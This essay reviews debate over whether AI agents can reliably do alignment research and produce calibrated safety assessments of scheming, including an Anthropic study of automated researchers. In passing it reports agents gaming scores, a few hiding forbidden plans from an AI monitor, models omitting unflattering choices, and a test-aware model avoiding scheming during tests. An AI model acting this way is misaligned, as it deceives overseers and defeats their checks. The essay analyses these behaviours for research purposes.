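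A Delphi exercise could work well on the flawed report if just one of seven reviewers noticed the shared templates. The other six would outvote her in an ordinary vote, but in a Delphi exercise they would read her objection, check the appendix and probably change their minds. If nobody noticed, further rounds would only bring the reviewers closer to the same mistaken answer, unless an AI critic raised the objection.

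Bowkis and colleagues also suggest designing the review process to make such things easier to find, for example by requiring AI agents to point out their important decisions. An agent that had to list every choice that could have changed its result might have mentioned the shared templates on the first page. This would take very little effort, but it relies on the agent to recognise which choices matter and report them honestly, and current models often leave out the ones that make their work look bad.

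In one of the first Delphi exercises, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest first estimate was 100 times the lowest, but by the final round it was only about twice the lowest. The experts had come much closer to agreement, but nobody could check whether they had come closer to the right number.

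## Why are AI safety assessments a hard case?

Like Dalkey and Helmer's experts, a company deciding whether to release a new AI model wants a number that nobody can look up. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "overall safety assessment" for an estimate, based on all the available evidence, of the probability that a model is not scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment could be a long formal report, one researcher's opinion or a survey of staff.

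A company needs an assessment that shows a low risk and is calibrated. If the assessments are calibrated and the company releases a hundred models, each with an estimated 1% chance of scheming, about one of them would be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues worry that companies relying on AI agents for alignment research will get assessments that look reassuring but are badly calibrated. They support this worry with an argument and ran no experiment of their own.

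### The argument, step by step

In the plan they criticise, people and the current AI agents research how to align the next generation of agents and write an overall safety assessment of it. If the assessment is good enough, the company releases the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. The hope is that if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the current one can always handle the research that the next one requires.

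This could go wrong even if every agent does its job as well as it can, because the research could still contain serious mistakes that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues focus on this case. They set aside the possibilities that the agents are scheming and sabotage the research, or that nobody finds a way to align the next generation.

The argument starts from the premise that AI agents will do a growing share of alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and does most of the transcript reading. People still choose the goals and put the assessments together. Bowkis and colleagues predict that agents will take over much of that too, until people resemble a funding body that reads reports from the researchers it pays.

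The next premise is that an overall safety assessment depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy judgements. Someone has to decide which research is worth doing, how much a result about a small model trained to lie reveals about the model the company wants to release, and how to combine many such results into one probability. There are no clear criteria for these judgements, and experts disagree about them. The claim that experts also err in a consistent direction has less support, because it is extrapolated from other fields.

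The argument also depends on mistakes surviving review. Decent evidence suggests they can: the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the errors planted in the papers they read, and current models often oversell their work. Bowkis and colleagues predict that mistakes will become harder to catch, but they accept that many of the mistakes AI agents make today are relatively easy to catch. They also say misaligned behaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive.

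The last premise is that a company may act on a wrong assessment before anyone corrects it. The mistake could be exposed by the release of a dangerous model, which makes the assessment unsafe to verify. This premise is conjecture, and it applies only to models that can do irreversible harm or hide their objectives until it is too late to switch them off. By contrast, OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic update within days.

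If all four premises hold, a company could follow the plan carefully, with honest agents and conscientious reviewers, and still release a misaligned model. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how likely this is.

### Why AI mistakes might be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss, so Bowkis and colleagues have to explain why AI agents would make matters worse. The explanation with the most evidence is that AI agents are trained for approval, which corrects the mistakes reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. People also want approval for their research, but their brains aren't adjusted thousands of times to get it, as a model's parameters are during training.

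AI agents may also make mistakes that human researchers rarely make, so reviewers might not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`. The model being tested could see the file name and avoid scheming during the test. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it. Subtler clues could also reveal a test, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from details that people don't notice.

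This explanation is fairly weak. An odd mistake can be easier to notice than an ordinary one, and once a reviewer has seen one revealing file name, she will check the others. Unfamiliar mistakes would be a lasting problem only if each new generation of agents made new kinds of mistakes.

A thousand copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so if one copy has a blind spot, they probably all do. Models from different companies may not be much more independent. Goel and colleagues found that these models make similar mistakes, and that the similarity was growing as models improved.

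Agents can also produce so much research that the connections between studies become harder to follow. Ten studies form 45 pairs, any of which might share a weakness, while a thousand studies form 499,500. Even checking every pair might miss some connections. Suppose studies A and B each have an even chance of being wrong, independently, and study C is wrong exactly when only one of A and B is wrong. No two of the studies' errors are correlated, but anyone who knows whether two of the studies are wrong can work out whether the third is.

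The most speculative reason is that the research may come to depend on arguments no person can follow. A milder version of this problem seems more likely to come first. People invented "performance gap recovered", which measures how much a strong model learns from a weak supervisor, but AI agents may eventually invent such measures themselves. A flaw in one would affect every later study that tried to improve its score.

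Carlsmith adds that when people judge a colleague's research, they usually have good reason to think the colleague was mostly trying to do it well, and they can rely on that where they can't check the work itself. They may not have such good reason to think this of an AI agent. Reviewers would then have to find more of the mistakes by examining the research, even if the agent made no more of them than a person would.

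### Ten studies that agree

Besides mistakes in single studies, Bowkis and colleagues describe a failure in which every study is sound within its stated uncertainty but the company combines the results incorrectly.

Suppose a company thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and ten studies each produce a verdict. If the model is safe, each study has an 80% chance of the verdict "safe". If it is unsafe, the chance is 40%. A "safe" verdict is therefore half as likely for an unsafe model, and each one halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If all ten verdicts are "safe" and the studies' errors are independent, then

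$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}=\left(\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1024}$$

which means about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe.

Now suppose that all ten studies depend on the same assumption. In the example that Bowkis and colleagues give, ten papers all take one theory of how AI agents behave for granted. Say there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and that if it is, every study has an 80% chance of the verdict "safe" whatever the model is like. Ten "safe" verdicts then give

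$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})}=0.9\times\frac{1}{1024}+0.1=0.101$$

or about a 9% chance that the model is unsafe. That is more than ninety times the first answer, from exactly the same verdicts.

| "Safe" verdicts, with none "unsafe" | Chance the model is unsafe, if errors are independent | Chance with a 10% risk of a false shared assumption |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
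| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

With a single study, the assumption hardly matters. Someone who reviewed the ten papers one at a time could reasonably approve each one, since each is almost as informative as stated. The mistake appears only when someone multiplies the results together. A company with a hundred studies could then be extremely confident and still face a 9% risk.

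A different kind of evidence would reduce the risk much more than another study of the same kind. An eleventh "safe" verdict from a study that relies on the same assumption would lower the risk from 9.2% to 9.1%. The same verdict from an equally accurate study that doesn't rely on the assumption would lower it to 4.8%. Research that tested the assumption and cut the chance that it is false from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to 1.1%.

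The agreement itself should make the company slightly suspicious. If the assumption is false, the studies tend to rate unsafe models "safe" too, so ten "safe" verdicts in a row are about twice as likely. Seeing them raises the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%.

These figures are invented, and a real assumption might be partly true or affect some studies more than others. But the example shows that the answer depends almost entirely on the 10%, which somebody has to estimate. The risk would be about 1% if that figure were 1%, and about 17% if it were 20%. None of the studies shows which figure is right. Estimating the chance that a whole field has a basic idea wrong is itself a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, and people can't attempt it for an assumption that nobody has noticed.

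The connections can also change suddenly. Many studies might reasonably assume that a model can't interfere with its own training. If a new generation of models learns to do so, all of those studies lose their value at once.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss several ways of dealing with this. An agent could pick a few key studies so that people have fewer connections to think about, but then the assessment depends on the agent's choice. Safety engineers use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which conclusions depend on which assumptions, with a probability attached to each. The calculation above is a very small network of this kind. Building a larger one would make people write their assumptions down, which seems well worth doing, but it can only include assumptions that somebody has thought of.

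A more unusual idea is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain as much of the information as possible. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones, and the new studies would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. People could then read all of the new studies themselves. But if the old studies shared a false assumption, new studies that preserved it would score very well.

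Existing forms of debate between AI systems don't solve the problem either. They treat a claim as a chain of reasoning, and a debater wins by finding one flawed step. In the example, all ten studies may have no such flaw. A critic would have to argue that the combined probability is too low because of something the studies have in common, and the judge would have to decide how much too low it is.

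Researchers could at least measure how good agents are at this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking them to predict sets of related events whose outcomes the experimenters already know. An agent that treated the events as independent would be overconfident, which would be visible in its score. The experiment would be fairly cheap and would replace some of the conjecture with data.

### The case for optimism

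Four months before the AISI paper appeared, Leike set out a much more hopeful view in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that his team can leave aligning a superintelligence to a model they build, as long as it is as good as they are at alignment research and aligned well enough that they trust it to do this research more than they trust themselves. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, that model could too, and much faster.

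Carlsmith makes the same case in more detail. He argues that building a human-level alignment researcher can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the researcher. He thinks building the researcher is probably much easier.

This makes the problem smaller. A reviewer is far more likely to judge human-level research correctly than superhuman research, and several of the AISI paper's reasons for concern become weaker. But before Leike's team can hand over its work, it needs grounds for trusting the model more than itself, and that judgement is still an overall safety assessment, though an easier one.

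Leike also points out that much of the research can be scored. Researchers can use the performance gap recovered to measure progress in scalable oversight, in learning from weak supervisors and in doing without labels. They can audit the alignment of finished models automatically. In control, the study of how to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, they can test their safeguards with automated attacks. In these areas, agents can try things and see what works without a person judging every idea.

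One commenter on the post said that researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered, but doubted that it reflects the hard thing they want to study. That seems right as a warning about what the score means, and the AISI argument applies here. The agents can raise the score, but somebody still has to decide what a higher score implies about a model that nobody has built yet.

Third, Leike argues that decisions requiring research taste take up a very small fraction of his team's time, so automating the engineering would let people get far more done even if agents never learn to make those decisions well. In an informal poll he mentions, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff rather than lose their AI assistants and coding tools.

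This is a good argument that AI agents will speed up alignment research, but the time a decision takes is a poor measure of how much it matters. Suppose a team spends 5% of its time on judgement calls that require taste. If agents did everything else instantly, the team could finish 20 times as many projects, but its members would spend the whole day on these calls. The calls would have to be as good as before, and the team would have less time to notice that an earlier one was wrong.

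Carlsmith is optimistic mainly because people have made a lot of clear progress in experimental sciences, and he expects them to evaluate experimental alignment research about as successfully. He would automate experimental research first and use it to improve how people judge the rest of alignment research. For example, agents could run huge numbers of experiments to test which kinds of AI assistance make human judges more accurate, or to study what happens inside a model when it answers a question.

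He expects commercial pressure to help too. A company that wants AI agents to do biology or build better models also needs to know whether their work is good, so it has a strong reason to invest in evaluation. But he warns that the resulting methods may arrive too late for alignment, and that mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment.

The scientific record supports Carlsmith's view when researchers can repeat their tests. Physicists found the fault behind the apparent faster-than-light neutrinos within months because they could measure again, without needing unusually good judgement at the start. Experiments on current models can also be repeated, and agents can run them quickly and safely. But an overall safety assessment has to be right before the test that matters.

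Carlsmith largely accepts this. He says that making an adequate safety case is at least partly conceptual work, because it requires combining different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk, and he thinks people have a poor record of evaluating such work. His disagreement with the AISI paper is therefore narrower than it looks. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of this work themselves to build a human-level AI alignment researcher, without much AI help that they can't check. He offers this as a judgement and doesn't claim to have shown it.

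### An exchange about correlated errors

The disagreement also came up under Leike's post, where Jacob Pfau, one of the four AISI authors, left the first comment. Pfau is optimistic that AI will soon speed up alignment research. But he argues that people can trust science because different groups work separately, make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have exceptional judgement. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, that protection would disappear.

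He adds that double-checking the fuzzy parts could not restore it, because they are everywhere. An agent writing ordinary research code decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. He also expects these decisions to get worse as models take on work beyond human ability. A model can now learn how to explain a proof from the many explanations people have written, but it will have fewer such examples for that work, and its training will depend more on what people happen to prefer.

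Leike, who appears to have written the reply, agrees that correlated errors are a concern. He predicts a period when agents do more and more of the work while people still evaluate the important results. People could then spot the errors that agents share and write instructions to get around them. He also says that most of the small fuzzy decisions arguably don't matter much. In his view, a company that only wants human-level research can train models on examples from human researchers, and going beyond that level would be a job for the automated researcher. But he calls getting better work out of models on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points of the plan.

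The first part of this works well for mistakes that agents share and people don't. A reviewer who keeps seeing revealing file names can tell every agent to stop using them. It doesn't work for a mistake that people and agents share, such as the false assumption behind the ten studies, because nobody would notice it. Agents that learn from human researchers' examples seem quite likely to pick up the researchers' assumptions too.

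The dispute over the small decisions is harder to settle. Most are probably harmless, as the reply claims. But nobody has a list of the ones that aren't, and even a routine choice like reusing twenty question templates can change what an experiment's results mean.

A follow-up, apparently by Pfau, raises a different worry. An agent that does many papers' worth of research in a week could develop an intuition for what is worth pursuing that it can't explain, as experienced scientists do. People would have to let that intuition guide the research without understanding it, or give up much of the speed that made the agents attractive.

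Neither side offered data, but they did engage with each other's arguments, since Leike was among the people who reviewed or discussed the AISI paper before it came out.

### What the automated researchers have done

Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), is the best evidence so far of what AI agents can do in this field. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and checked how much the model improved on three to five benchmarks. They shared results and built on one another's code.

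Chen and colleagues made the task hard to cheat on. The agents never saw the test questions, couldn't copy answers from a stronger model and had to leave the small model's general abilities largely intact. The score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third would score zero.

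According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about. The methods the researchers chose for further tests generally worked in open-ended conversations, and they still worked on larger models.

The agents also did better than 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and a person $150, so a company may prefer agents even though the comparison was unfair.

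This strongly supports Leike's claim that agents can make progress wherever researchers have a score, but it doesn't contradict the AISI argument. The researchers chose these ten failures partly because benchmarks for them existed, and they warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

On Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper makes a slightly weaker claim, that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance decide this, rather than open-ended human judgement. The paper's wording is more accurate, because people still used their judgement earlier, when they chose the benchmarks, and AI graders scored some of the answers.

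The methods in the study were also correlated, because the agents tended to settle on one approach to each problem, usually the most popular one in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If such an approach had a weakness that the benchmarks missed, nearly every method for that problem would have shared it.

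In the earlier experiment on weak supervision, Wen and colleagues also found that agents left to choose their own directions soon converged on a few. Giving each agent a different starting point prevented this and led to better scores, but different starting points did not affect scores in the August study.

This is evidence that AI agents choose similar methods, but it doesn't show that they make the same mistakes or that they are more alike than people, who also follow the literature. On sycophancy and power seeking, an AI judge gave the winning methods novelty scores of 39 and 42, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When the researchers accepted only methods that the judge considered novel, the scores rose to 64 and 66, so a company that wants more variety can require it. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the conversation tests, one did much better than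 the method it replaced and the other did worse.

Keeping agents independent may make them less effective, however. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23% to 17%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be luck. If it is real, a company in a hurry has a reason to let its agents share everything, even though this can also spread their mistakes.

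Chen and colleagues detected cheating by AI agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most cases were fairly innocent, with an agent resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI monitor that checked their code. The researchers found these cases partly because the agents had written down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not be so open.

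Chen and colleagues tested something close to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, in which one generation of AI aligns the next. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score across the ten failures, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8.

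That result is impressive for so little data. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve its score on the same automated audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covered only the ten failures, while Anthropic's own training has to deal with many others. No one asked Sonnet 5 to estimate the probability that the model it had trained was pursuing a hidden objective. If it had said 1%, the researchers would have had no known correct answer to compare that with.
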